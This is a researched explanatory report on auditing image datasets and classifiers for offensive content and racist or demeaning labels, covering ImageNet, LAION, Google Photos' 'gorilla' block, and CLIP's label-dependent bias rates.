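Crawford and Paglen had pointed out a problem with withdrawing datasets a year earlier, when others were disappearing from university servers. People have already downloaded the data and trained systems on it, and outsiders can no longer inspect it to explain how those systems behave. VentureBeat counted more than 1,700 citations of Tiny Images. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, notes that it was the source of two smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The laboratory asked everyone to delete their copies but could not check that they did.

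Such audits also fall unfairly on public datasets. Anyone could audit Tiny Images, but Prabhu and Birhane could say almost nothing about JFT-300M, a private collection of more than 300 million images used in several celebrated papers, because outsiders could not see it.

### Offensive pictures under harmless labels

For the second search, Prabhu and Birhane used the competition version of ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images. Nearly all its labels name objects and animals, so a word search would find almost nothing. Journalists had already reported voyeuristic and pornographic pictures in ImageNet, and Prabhu and Birhane wanted to produce a checked list of them.

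Five volunteers could not look at 1.3 million pictures, so software narrowed the field. An openly available classifier gave each image a probability for five classes: drawings, hentai (pornographic cartoons), neutral, porn and sexy. For an image $x$, the researchers added three of these to get an NSFW ("not safe for work") score:

$$\text{NSFW}(x)=P(\text{hentai}\mid x)+P(\text{porn}\mid x)+P(\text{sexy}\mid x)$$

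They averaged the scores within each category and plotted the averages against another program's guesses at the gender of the people shown. A clustering algorithm grouped five categories that had high scores and showed mostly women: *bikini* (0.86), two kinds of one-piece swimsuit (0.80 and 0.77), *miniskirt* (0.62) and *brassiere* (0.61).

This left about 7,000 pictures. The volunteers, three men and two women, sorted them into voyeuristic beach photographs, pictures taken up women's skirts, exposed genitals, and pornography. They counted a picture as pornography only if it also carried pornographic wording. Prabhu and Birhane kept the 61 pictures on which all five volunteers agreed (a summary card in the same paper says 62). Of these, 24 were beach photographs from the *bikini* category.

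VentureBeat's article and *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (Biderman and Scheirer, 2020) later said, mistakenly, that Tiny Images contained the upskirt photographs that Prabhu and Birhane reported finding in ImageNet.

The figure of 61 is a minimum, and probably well below the true number, because the volunteers saw about half a per cent of the images and one dissenting vote was enough to exclude a picture. The paper also mentions a photograph with exposed genitals from the *kimono* category, which is not among the five. The photograph is by the Japanese photographer Nobuyoshi Araki. Whether such an image counts depends on where the auditor is, since it may be art in one country and illegal to possess in another.

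Consent is even harder to judge, because it isn't visible in an image. The volunteers could only infer from the angle or the setting that a woman on a beach did not know about the camera. Prabhu and Birhane checked some pictures of children in Open Images, another large dataset, by asking the uploader. They also ran some ImageNet pictures through a commercial face search engine and identified teachers, medical staff and professors. They withheld the details because publishing them would have drawn attention to the victims.

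Their search also relied on software that guesses gender from photographs, a practice they call "scientifically flawed", and they acknowledge the paradox of using it. The software's results were also inconsistent. They ran two face analysis programs over ImageNet and compared the averages for each category. The programs agreed closely on how many people the pictures showed (a correlation of 0.97), less well on the balance of men and women (0.72), and poorly on age (0.57).

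### When the labels are captions

Newer datasets have no fixed list of labels to read. LAION-400M, which a volunteer group released in 2021, pairs 414 million images from the web with their alt text. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) examined it within weeks of its release.

One audit started with searches for innocent words on a dataset's public search page. *Asian*, *Nigerian*, *aunty*, *mummy*, *big* and *abuela* (Spanish for "grandmother") all brought up images from pornographic sites, some of them showing rape.

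LAION had said that fewer than 1% of the images were unsafe for work. The search engine, which used OpenAI's model CLIP to decide which images matched a word, might have been at fault, so the researchers searched the captions directly for three words: *desi* (a term for South Asian people and culture), *nun* and *latina*. They then checked whether the caption or web address of each match contained any of seven terms, such as *porn*, *sex*, *adult* and *hot*, and compared the result with the dataset's safety flag, which CLIP had also produced.

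| Word in the caption | Matches | Matches with a listed term | Flag on those: "unlikely" to be unsafe | Flag: "unsure" | Flag: "NSFW" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 79% | 19% | 1% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 38% | 54% | 9% |

Birhane and colleagues conclude that the flag is unreliable. It disagrees with the word list, but the table alone isn't enough to tell which of the two is wrong. The researchers describe a simple check for whether the terms appeared in either field. If the check counted terms inside longer words, *hot* would also have matched *photo*, *hotel* and *shot*, and *photo* is common in the web addresses of images. The researchers accept that a proper filter would need something far more sophisticated than string matching.

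They also found many harmless pictures with obscene words in their captions. A word search counts these pairs as hits because the captions are obscene, but an image search does not because the pictures are harmless.

A person could settle much of this by looking at a few hundred randomly chosen pictures from each row of the table. Researchers understandably hesitate to do this. Birhane and colleagues report that the work gave them nausea and headaches, and they did it alone, away from their offices, so that colleagues wouldn't see the images.

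Biderman and Scheirer suggest that datasets of this size should at least undergo "smoke testing", the software engineering term for a quick set of checks that is far from complete but reveals obvious failures. For a dataset, these checks would be targeted searches for hate speech, profanity and pornography. The three-word search on LAION-400M is a good example. It gives no reliable rate for the whole dataset, but together with the search results it was enough to show that the makers' reassurance needed further checking.

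### The detector has errors of its own

All the picture searches above need a classifier to find a forbidden type of image among millions. That classifier learned from pictures that people had labelled, and it may have the same biases that the audit is meant to detect.

Two journalists for the Guardian ran into these biases when they tested image moderation tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Social media companies can buy such tools to find pornography and violence, and some also score "raciness", or how sexually suggestive a picture is. The journalists tried hundreds of photographs of men and women in underwear, exercising or having medical tests. Pulitzer Center's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) carries the results:

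| Photograph | Result |
|---|---|
| Two women in underwear | Microsoft: 96% racy |
| Two men in underwear | Microsoft: 14% racy |
| Demonstration of a breast examination, from the US National Cancer Institute | Microsoft: 82% "explicitly sexual"; Amazon: "explicit nudity"; Google: highest raciness score |
| A pregnant belly | Microsoft: 90% "sexually suggestive"; Google: "very likely" racy |

One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then photographed himself. A photo of him bare-chested in long trousers scored below 22% on Microsoft's tool. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and was 99% when the bra was beside him.

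This is the most informative part of the investigation, because the person stayed the same and only the bra changed. It suggests that the tool had learned to treat a common piece of women's clothing as sexual in itself. The other results are individual examples, and a reader can't tell how typical those examples are because the article gives no average scores for the hundreds of pictures. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that her team's initial results did not suggest more false alarms for women than for men, but the article does not include those results.

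Mauro also posted the two underwear pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In an hour, the picture of women got 8 views and the picture of men got 655. This comparison uses only one post of each kind, and LinkedIn did not confirm that it ranks posts by these scores.

There is also no correct answer to measure against. Birhane told the journalists that people can agree on what a table is but not on what is racy. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face guessed that straight men had probably labelled the training pictures. The tests date from about 2021, and the companies may well have changed their tools since.

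The same kind of bias could distort an audit. Prabhu and Birhane found that the categories with the highest NSFW scores mostly showed young women. If their classifier resembled the commercial ones, it produced part of this pattern. Their figures suggest that it was reacting largely to clothing. The average score in *bikini* was 0.86, yet the volunteers found that fewer than 1% of the shortlisted pictures belonged to one of the four kinds.

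Having people check the hits removes false alarms, so the 61 pictures are solid findings regardless of the classifier's accuracy. But it doesn't recover pictures that the classifier missed, because nobody looks at those. If pictures of men in changing rooms got low scores, for instance, voyeuristic ones would never have reached the volunteers.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the images the classifier passed, but the sample has to be large. Suppose the volunteers had also examined 1,000 random pictures from the rest of ImageNet and found nothing offensive. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the remaining 1.3 million pictures, or nearly 4,000, could still be offensive.

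Dataset builders also use classifiers to choose what to include. LAION kept an image only if CLIP gave it and its caption a similarity of at least 0.3. Birhane and colleagues tried this rule on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The caption "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, so the filter would have dropped the pair. A caption calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31 and would have passed. The example shows that a filter can score a demeaning caption above an accurate one, but they chose it to make that point, and it doesn't show how often this happens.

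### Matching against lists of known images

Auditors can search for known images of child sexual abuse without relying on a classifier. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short codes computed from images that trained analysts have confirmed as illegal. An auditor's software computes the same kind of code for each image in a dataset and looks for matches, so nobody has to view the images again. Some hashes match only identical files, while others still match after someone has resized or compressed the image.

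David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this method in 2023 on LAION-5B, the far larger successor to LAION-400M. He reported 3,226 suspected entries, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. His search still relied partly on a classifier, because he used the dataset's own safety scores to choose which of the billions of entries to check first. He could therefore have missed illegal images with low scores. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a cleaned version, without 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection groups. LAION's datasets store web addresses rather than pictures, and many of those addresses had probably stopped working by then.

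In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported a similar problem in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. The Centre found more than 120 images of known victims in the collection. The tools that auditors use to find abusive images can therefore have such images in their training data.

A match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score, because an analyst has already examined that image. But a list contains only what someone has found and reported, so matching misses new photographs and newly generated AI images. It can also miss a listed image that has been heavily edited. A dataset with no matches may therefore still contain abusive images.

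These lists also cover only the kinds of image their maintainers collect. A list of child abuse images would not include a voyeuristic photograph of an adult on a beach. To find such photographs, auditors still need either a classifier and people willing to check its results, or a complaint from someone who recognises herself in one.

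## What happened when Google Photos tagged Black people as gorillas?

On Sunday 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in New York, found that Google Photos had automatically labelled a series of pictures of himself and a friend at a concert "gorilla". Alciné and his friend are both Black. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the word. Journalists tested that fix in 2018 and 2023 by searching for gorillas in photo collections that contained them, and both times the app found none.

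### The apology and the promised repairs

The app was about a month old. According to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), Alciné was looking through its new automatic categories and had already seen that it correctly recognised his brother's graduation. He posted a screenshot on Twitter with the words "My friend's not a gorilla" and asked what sample images Google had used.

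Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social products, answered him, and Google dealt with the label within 14 hours. A company representative told the news agency AFP that Google was "appalled and genuinely sorry", as The Express Tribune's *Google apologises after photo app tags black couple as 'gorillas'* (2015) reports.

Zunger said Google was working on both "linguistics and image recognition", according to Gephardt Daily's *Google Apologizes for Photo App that Tagged Black Couple as 'Gorillas'*. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* quotes him more fully. The linguistic work concerned "words to be careful about in photos of people", and the image recognition work included "better recognition of dark-skinned faces". In the meantime, Google would no longer apply the label *gorilla* to groups of photos.

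A rule about which words to avoid when tagging photos of people would work on pairings. For instance, an app could show *gorilla* only when its score for *person* is below 0.05. A zoo photograph that scores 0.95 for *gorilla* and 0.01 for *person* would keep the *gorilla* tag, while a concert photograph that scores 0.80 for *gorilla* and 0.15 for *person* would lose it. The rule fails if the model doesn't detect the person in a photo, so it would also need the better recognition that Zunger promised.

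Google instead kept the emergency measure and withheld the tag *gorilla* from every picture. In audit terms, it treated *gorilla* as a problematic tag, although the harm had come from a problematic pairing of that tag with photos of Black people.

### Why the pairing is demeaning

Tagging ordinary concert photos with *gorilla*, an ordinary animal name, was insulting because of a long history of comparing Black people to apes. Alciné told WNYC that he knew the word as a term for Black people. He connected it with slavery, when people thought to resemble apes were considered suited to field work.

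*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) traces the comparison back to the thirteenth century. Later scholars made it look scientific. Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* names Christoph Meiners and Louis Agassiz, who claimed in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries that non-white people had a separate origin, which in effect made them another species. Organisers of ethnographic exhibitions displayed people behind fences or alongside animals. The last such event in Europe was in France in 1994.

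People still insult Black people by comparing them to apes. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* cites racist portrayals of Black footballers in Europe and the description of Michelle Obama as an "ape in heels". It also reports dehumanising images of Black people labelled "gorilla" in LAION, the collection of web images and captions described in the previous section. A model trained on captions written as insults can learn to associate Black people with gorillas.

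Zunger wrote at the time that the app had also confused white faces with dogs and seals. He posted no examples or figures, so nobody outside Google can tell how common those errors were. If he was right, a performance-based audit might have found similar error rates for Black and white people and reported no disparity. But a white man whose holiday picture is tagged *seal* will probably find it funny, while the tag *gorilla* repeats an old racist insult against Black people. An incidence-based audit can reflect this difference because the people who write its list can take that history into account.

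### Explanations for the error

PetaPixel reports that the training data contained too few photos of Black people. In an essay two years after the incident, Zunger wrote that the data had included a wide range of people of all races and colours, though he thought that photographers' idea of a good image still favoured white faces. Both accounts could be true, since a dataset can include people of every race but few pictures of some of them. Without numbers, it is hard to say how much of the error the data explains.

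More data might not have fixed the problem quickly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC that people would have to explain a machine's specific mistakes to it, and that this would take "thousands or millions of examples".

Former employees told The New York Times in 2023 that Google had done too little testing before the launch. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* similarly suggests that Google may have launched the product before its quality control was ready.

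Such a test needs many photos to reliably catch a rare error. If the app mislabels one in 1,000 photos of Black people, testers who try 500 such photos have a 61% chance of seeing no error. With 5,000 photos, that chance falls below 1%. Errors can also cluster on the same people, as they did in Alciné's pictures, so the photos need to show many different people.

A former employee told the Times that, a few years after the Photos incident, software for Google's Nest home security cameras mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that the company fixed the problem before customers had the feature. prog.world's *Why Google and Apple Photo Search Can't Find Monkeys*, a summary of the Times article, also describes the incident. The account depends on one unnamed person, and there are no published figures on how often the error occurred or details of how Google fixed it.

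Cameras of this kind need their own test. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that a model used for Google Photos would do badly on Nest footage, because it probably learned from handheld pictures that were mostly centred and well lit. Even if a test on people's photo libraries found no problem tags, the same model could still produce them on footage of a dark doorstep.

### Wired's test in 2018

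Tom Simonite of the magazine Wired loaded Google Photos with 40,000 images containing animals, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2018), a public collection of AI failures. He then searched for animals by name. According to Đuđić Kalinin's *There, I fixed it*, the app was impressive at finding many kinds of animal and returned results for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan", but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey".

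The four searches most likely came back empty because Google had blocked those words. Wired had chosen the pictures, so it knew they included the animals, and a model that can find gibbons and marmosets should be able to find a gorilla.

A Google spokesperson confirmed this, saying that the company had censored "gorilla" from searches and image tags after the 2015 incident and that the other three words were "also blocked today", according to the newsletter Import AI (2018). It is unclear when Google blocked those three. Đuđić Kalinin writes that it did so more recently, while Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) implies that Google removed all four after the apology.

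Wired also searched for people by race. "African American" returned only a grazing antelope. "Black man", "black woman" and "black person" returned black-and-white photographs, which the app had sorted by gender but not by skin colour. These results suggest that Google was also restricting racial categories, though the app may have treated "black" as a description of the photograph. Either way, an auditor could not have used the app's search to collect pictures of Black people for a test.

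### The New York Times test in 2023

Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill of The New York Times used a much smaller collection, 44 images of people, animals and objects, but tried it on four companies' products. PetaPixel reports the results for Google and Apple, and prog.world those for Microsoft and Amazon. The table sets them beside Wired's:

| Photo app | Year | Search for "gorilla" | Searches for other primates | Searches for other animals |
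|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | 2018 | Nothing | Baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans found; chimpanzees and monkeys not | Many species found |
| Google Photos | 2023 | Nothing | Nothing for baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys | Cats and kangaroos found |
| Apple Photos | 2023 | Only images containing the written word | Most not found | Found |
| Amazon Photos | 2023 | Almost all primates | Too many results | Too many results |
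| Microsoft OneDrive | 2023 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Forty-four images are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they can be enough to detect a blocked word. If a search normally finds nine in ten clear pictures of an animal, it has only a one in 1,000 chance of missing three separate gorilla pictures.

The Microsoft row shows that OneDrive, like Google Photos, returned no gorillas, but it returned no cats or kangaroos either, which is evidence of a weak search tool. A test using only "gorilla" would have missed this difference and grouped OneDrive's result with Google's.

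Amazon had apparently not blocked the word, since it returned results for every search. But its tool was imprecise, and a search for gorillas brought up nearly every primate in the collection. Confusing apes with monkeys is not offensive, but an auditor should check carefully whether a tool that returns so many other primates for *gorilla* ever returns people.

Searching Apple Photos for "gorilla" returned only pictures in which the word appeared, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple had therefore not banned the search term, and seems to have withheld only the visual tag. Apple declined to comment, so it is an inference that the block was deliberate, whereas Google has confirmed its own.

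Apple's app already had this gap in 2019. *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* (2019) describes typing "gorilla" into the app and getting no results, although the writer's collection contained photos of gorillas. Apple had no scandal like Google's, but it may have copied the precaution after seeing what happened to Google.

Google Photos found baboons and orangutans in Wired's 2018 test but not in the Times's 2023 test. Google probably extended its block in between. Its spokesman told the Times that the company prevents the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, which includes baboons and orangutans, but neither was among the four blocked words Google confirmed in 2018. The sizes of the two collections could also partly explain the difference, because the app is more likely to miss every baboon picture when there are one or two than when there are dozens.

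### Whether the model still makes the error

Neither test shows whether Google's model still confuses Black people with gorillas. Alciné complained about a wrong tag on a person, while the journalists searched for a correct tag on an ape. Once Google has blocked the word, the search returns nothing, however often the underlying model makes the mistake.

Google's engineers could have greatly improved the recognition of dark skin in those eight years, but outsiders could not have seen this by searching for gorillas, because Google had not restored the word. Commentators have often concluded more than such a search can show. PetaPixel writes that Google "has not fixed anything", and *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* describes the problem as unsolved.

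Google's stated reason for keeping the block was that the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". This suggests that the company did not trust its model completely, but it says little about how good the model was. If each of the app's nearly half a billion monthly searchers had just one picture that the model might confuse, and it got one in a million wrong, 500 people would see what Alciné saw. A company could have an excellent model and still decide that finding gorillas isn't worth that. (What users lose by such blocks is the subject of a later section.)

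In 2018 an outsider could still have tested the model indirectly, because searches for *baboon* and *orangutan* worked. An auditor could have uploaded thousands of pictures of Black people and searched for those words. Any picture returned would have shown that the model was still mislabelling Black people, but with a related label. By 2023 those searches returned nothing, so this test no longer worked either.

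Some testing is still possible with broader words and other products. Kayser-Bril reports that a Berlin lawyer's iPhone had labelled pictures of Black people "Animal". Kayser-Bril then tried cartoon characters in Google's tagging service for developers, which in most cases labelled a character as an animal once he put a dark overlay on its skin. A Google director called the result "unacceptable". Cartoons are a poor substitute for photographs, and a white colleague of Kayser-Bril's reported that her iPhone had labelled her children "Animal" as well. But the overlay test changed only the skin colour, so it is better evidence of a racial error than repeated searches for gorillas that return nothing.

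### Flickr in 2015 and Facebook in 2021

Google had a warning from an earlier case at Flickr, a photo-sharing site then owned by Yahoo. Flickr launched automatic tags in May 2015, and users were complaining within two weeks. CNN (2015) reported that the site had tagged photographer Corey Deshon's portrait of a Black man called William as *ape* and *animal*. The article appeared more than five weeks before Alciné found his label, so anyone listing forbidden pairings for Google Photos could have taken this one from the news.

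Flickr had also applied *ape* and *animal* to a white woman wearing face paint, and CNN concluded that the software did not seem to take skin colour into account. Two pictures are too few to support that conclusion, because Flickr might have made the mistake far more often with Black people. Only a count could show whether it did. The face paint could also be an innocent explanation for the woman's tags, and William's portrait may not have had one. Even if the error rates were equal, the tag on William's portrait repeats a racist insult, unlike the one on hers.

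Flickr also applied offensive tags that had nothing to do with anyone's appearance, such as *sport* and *jungle gym* on photographs of concentration camps. An auditor who had listed every animal word for pictures of people would have missed these, because catching them requires a separate entry that pairs places of atrocity with words for play.

Flickr told users that deleting a wrong tag would teach the software to do better. Privacy International's *Image recognition software fails at automated tagging* reports that Flickr also removed some of the tags from its vocabulary. Google used the same remedy a few weeks later.

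In 2021, a Facebook prompt below a Daily Mail video asked viewers whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The video, posted in June 2020, showed a white man apparently calling the police about a group of Black men celebrating a birthday, followed by an unrelated clip of officers arresting a Black tenant at his own home. Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, posted a screenshot of the prompt after a friend received it. Facebook apologised the next day for an "unacceptable error" and switched off the whole topic recommendation feature, as Michigan Public reports.

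*Primates* was not among the four words that Google confirmed in 2018, so an audit that copied Google's list would have missed this prompt. A check for accuracy alone would also have missed it, because all humans are primates. But no one offers viewers of an ordinary birthday video more "videos about primates", and readers who saw the prompt understood the comparison at once.

The video had been online for more than a year when Groves complained. It isn't clear whether Facebook had been showing the prompt all that time or had only recently started. As with Google Photos and Flickr, the public learned of the error because someone who saw it happened to post about it. Such reports show that an error occurred, but not how many people saw it and didn't report it.

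### No published test of the Gemini-based search

Google added its older "classic" search to Ask Photos, the Gemini-based search in Google Photos, to speed up simple requests. In March 2026, after users complained, the company announced a switch that lets them return to classic search alone, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026).

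Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the new search can find gorillas or ever returns people when a user searches for gorillas. The latest published test of these words in Google Photos appears to be the one in the Times from May 2023, which covered only the old search.

Its result may not carry over. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* says that a simple search such as "dog" usually needs only the first page of results, while Gemini models keep working in the background on more complex requests. A block on single words might therefore stop "gorilla" but let through "the big ape we saw at the zoo". A new audit would have to try both kinds of request, with classic search switched on and off. To learn more than the 2018 and 2023 tests could, the auditor would also have to put many photographs of Black volunteers in the same library as photographs of apes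 and count how often a request for an ape returns a person.

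## Do later systems still make demeaning pairings?

Some do, but the rate an auditor finds depends heavily on which labels the model can choose from. In *Person, Human, Neither* (2021), Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues tested whether taggers miss that a picture shows a human at all, a failure related to the 2015 error in Google Photos. They identified the tags that six commercial taggers use for a human (*person*, *human* and *people*) and counted how many of the 597 neutral portraits in the Chicago Face Database got none of them.

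| Tagger | Portraits with no tag for a human | Of those, tagged *face* |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0 | |
| Microsoft | 0 | |
| IBM Watson | 1 | 0 |
| Imagga | 8 | 8 |
| Clarifai | 12 | 6 |
| Google | 492 | 482 |

The output probably dates from 2018, since Google had stopped tagging these portraits *person* by August 2021.

Google gave no human tag to 94% of the women and 70% of the men. Barlas and colleagues write that Black women had the highest error rates. This is true of Imagga, where Black women were five of the eight left without a human tag, but not of Google, which accounts for nearly all the missing tags. Google gave no human tag to 88% of the Black women, 96% of the white women and all 56 of the Latina women.

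A missing tag is also weak evidence of an insult. Google tagged nearly all of its 492 portraits *face*, and it may have tagged some *man* or *woman*, which were not on the list of human tags. Clarifai's tag *no person* is worse because it is an explicit denial that anyone is there. Clarifai applied it to two portraits, both of Black people. A third of the portraits show Black people, so two portraits picked at random would both show Black people about one time in nine.

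*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that Amazon applied the tag *person* to 399 of 400 pictures of individuals, while Clarifai applied it to only 56. Clarifai also has the tag *people*, which it defines as a group, so it may have detected a human in many of the other pictures but tagged them *people*.

### How CLIP assigns a label

All six taggers had fixed vocabularies. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, accepts any label that a user types in. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, a user writes candidate phrases such as "a photo of a criminal", and CLIP computes the similarity between the photograph and each phrase. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, give the formula that turns the similarities $s$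 into probabilities:

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{100\,s_j}}{\sum_k e^{100\,s_k}}$$

The denominator sums over every candidate phrase, so the probabilities always add up to 1, even if no phrase fits. The factor of 100 also turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability.

Suppose a portrait of a woman has a similarity of 0.26 to "a photo of a criminal" and 0.24 to "a photo of a human being". With only these two phrases, *criminal* gets 88%. If the user adds "a photo of a woman", with a similarity of 0.29, *criminal* falls to 5%. The model, the portrait and the portrait's similarity to *criminal* are the same in both cases.

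### OpenAI's test

In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, tested CLIP on 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a dataset of faces balanced by race, gender and age. They gave the model 14 ordinary labels, one for each combination of seven races and two genders, and seven demeaning ones: *animal*, *gorilla*, *chimpanzee*, *orangutan*, *thief*, *criminal* and *suspicious person*.

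| Race in FairFace | Given an animal label | Given a crime label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Overall, 4.9% of the pictures got an animal label. The rate for Black people was about three times as high (confidence interval 12.6% to 16.4%), a gap far too large to be sampling error. Agarwal and colleagues pooled the four animal labels, so the table doesn't show how many of these pictures CLIP matched with apes. CLIP gave crime labels to 16.5% of the pictures of men and 9.8% of the pictures of women.

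Surprisingly, white people got the most crime labels, perhaps because of the other labels CLIP could choose. Web captions probably mention that someone is East Asian more often than that someone is white, because many writers treat white as the default. If so, CLIP would match race labels less strongly to white faces and would be more likely to choose *criminal* for them. The column would then partly measure how strongly CLIP matches faces to race labels, which would make it a poor guide to whom CLIP associates with crime.

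The results by age show the same problem more clearly. People under 20 got the most labels of both kinds, with about 14% labelled as animals and 18% as criminals. None of the 14 ordinary labels was meant for children, so the researchers added *child* and ran the test again. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, gives the combined rates of animal and crime labels:

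| Age | Without *child* | With *child* |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding the tag *child* removed most of the apparently demeaning tags from images of small children, but it changed almost nothing for adults, because *child* fits them no better than the existing tags did.

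The test forces CLIP to choose from a bad list, but anyone who builds a product on CLIP also has to write a list, and may well forget to include a label for children, as OpenAI's researchers did at first. The 35% is therefore a fair estimate of what such a product would do with that list, although it is a poor guide to what CLIP would do with another. An auditor who reports a rate for a model of this kind needs to publish the whole list of labels with it, including the harmless ones.

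Results also depend on which demeaning words an auditor lists. In one FairFace comparison in *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (2025), CLIP's result was 75.7 for *fraudster*, 29.4 for *criminal* and 17.1 for *thief*. An auditor who had listed only *thief* would have seen a much milder result.

Agarwal and colleagues also varied the confidence threshold in a test with pictures of members of the US Congress and 300 occupation labels. At a 4% threshold, the top labels for both men and women included *lawmaker* and *legislator*. At 0.5%, *prisoner* and *mobster* appeared for men and *nanny* and *housekeeper* for women. The average score across 300 labels is 0.33%, so the lower threshold lets in labels with CLIP scores only slightly above average.

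### What happens as the training data grows

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data. Volunteers have since trained open versions on LAION-400M, which has 400 million web images with captions, and on the English part of its successor, which has about 2 billion. Birhane and colleagues used 14 of these models to test whether more data makes the demeaning labels more or less likely. They kept OpenAI's seven demeaning labels, replaced the 14 ordinary ones with *human being*, and ran the models on the 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database.

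The animal labels scored close to zero in every model. (According to one sentence in the paper, the models assigned animal labels instead of *human being*, but this contradicts the scores and seems to be a slip.) The crime labels scored much higher. A smaller model trained on LAION-400M had a rate for *criminal* of 66% for Black people, 52% for Latino people, 37% for white people and 24% for Asian people. The rates for the largest architecture were 77%, 71%, 61% and 28%, in the same order. One model trained on the smaller dataset labelled nearly every Black man a criminal.

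The effect of more data depended on model size. When the training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, the rate for *criminal* in the largest architecture rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller ones, it fell by 20% and 47%, respectively. The paper does not make clear whether these are relative changes or percentage points. An earlier version of the study, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, reported only that the problem worsened with scale, and that the association between Black men's faces and *criminal* grew fivefold. The later paper reports its results more carefully, but its abstract still opens with the general claim that *criminal* labels increased with more data.

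The claim about large models rests on little evidence. Only three of the 14 models have the largest architecture, and two of those appear to be consecutive saves from one training run on LAION-400M. The comparison therefore seems to cover only one training run on each dataset, and chance differences between runs could account for some of the gap.

The list of labels partly explains the high rates for *criminal*. The only harmless option was "a photo of a human being", which people seldom use to caption a portrait. The portraits may also have contributed, because their neutral expressions and plain backgrounds make them look rather like police booking photographs. Neither explanation accounts for the differences between races, since the photographic setup and the list of labels were the same for everyone.

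Birhane and colleagues concede much of this. They write that someone could "trivially" flip the results by changing the labels, the harmless default, the wording of the phrases or the model. Their defence is that they copied OpenAI's labels and the standard example code. This answers the suspicion that they picked a setup to suit their argument, but it doesn't show that the trend would hold with a different one. They could have checked by repeating the test with *person*, *man* and *woman*.

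They also criticise OpenAI for testing on only 10,000 pictures when it had trained on 400 million. But 10,000 pictures are plenty for estimating a rate of 5%, as OpenAI's narrow confidence intervals show. The labels and the kind of photograph matter far more than the number of pictures.

In preliminary work, Birhane and colleagues found that *criminal* scores correlated with facial measurements, such as width-to-height ratio and cheekbone prominence. If this holds up, these models have learned associations that resemble physiognomy, the discredited idea that facial features reveal character.

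Other research on scale is mixed. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* that CLIP models trained on larger datasets more closely match the structure of people's biases about faces and reproduce subtler ones. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* summarises a 2025 study by Al Sahili and colleagues as suggesting that the make-up of the data matters more than its size.

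### Tracing the association to the captions

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* tries to examine that make-up directly. Its researchers ran a person detector over the whole dataset and discarded boxes too small to judge, which left about 200 million people, too many to label by hand. They had three vision-language models label samples by apparent gender and race, then trained classifiers on the cases where the models agreed (for a rare "mixed gender" category, two out of three were sometimes enough). The classifiers then labelled the full set of people.

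Two people checked 648 of the pictures. For race, their agreement with the classifier was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect, and their agreement with each other was 0.65. The classifier is about as reliable as a human at this task, but neither is very reliable. Annotators often mistook white, Latino and Middle Eastern people for one another, so the figures for those groups are the least certain, including the large excess of crime words in captions of Middle Eastern people reported earlier.

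These counts can be set beside the results of Birhane and colleagues, who tested models trained on the same dataset:

| Group | Crime words in LAION-400M captions, compared with expectation | Rate for *criminal* in a small model trained on LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +51% | 66% |
| Latino | +19% | 52% |
| White | −22% | 37% |
| Asian | −22% (East Asian) | 24% |

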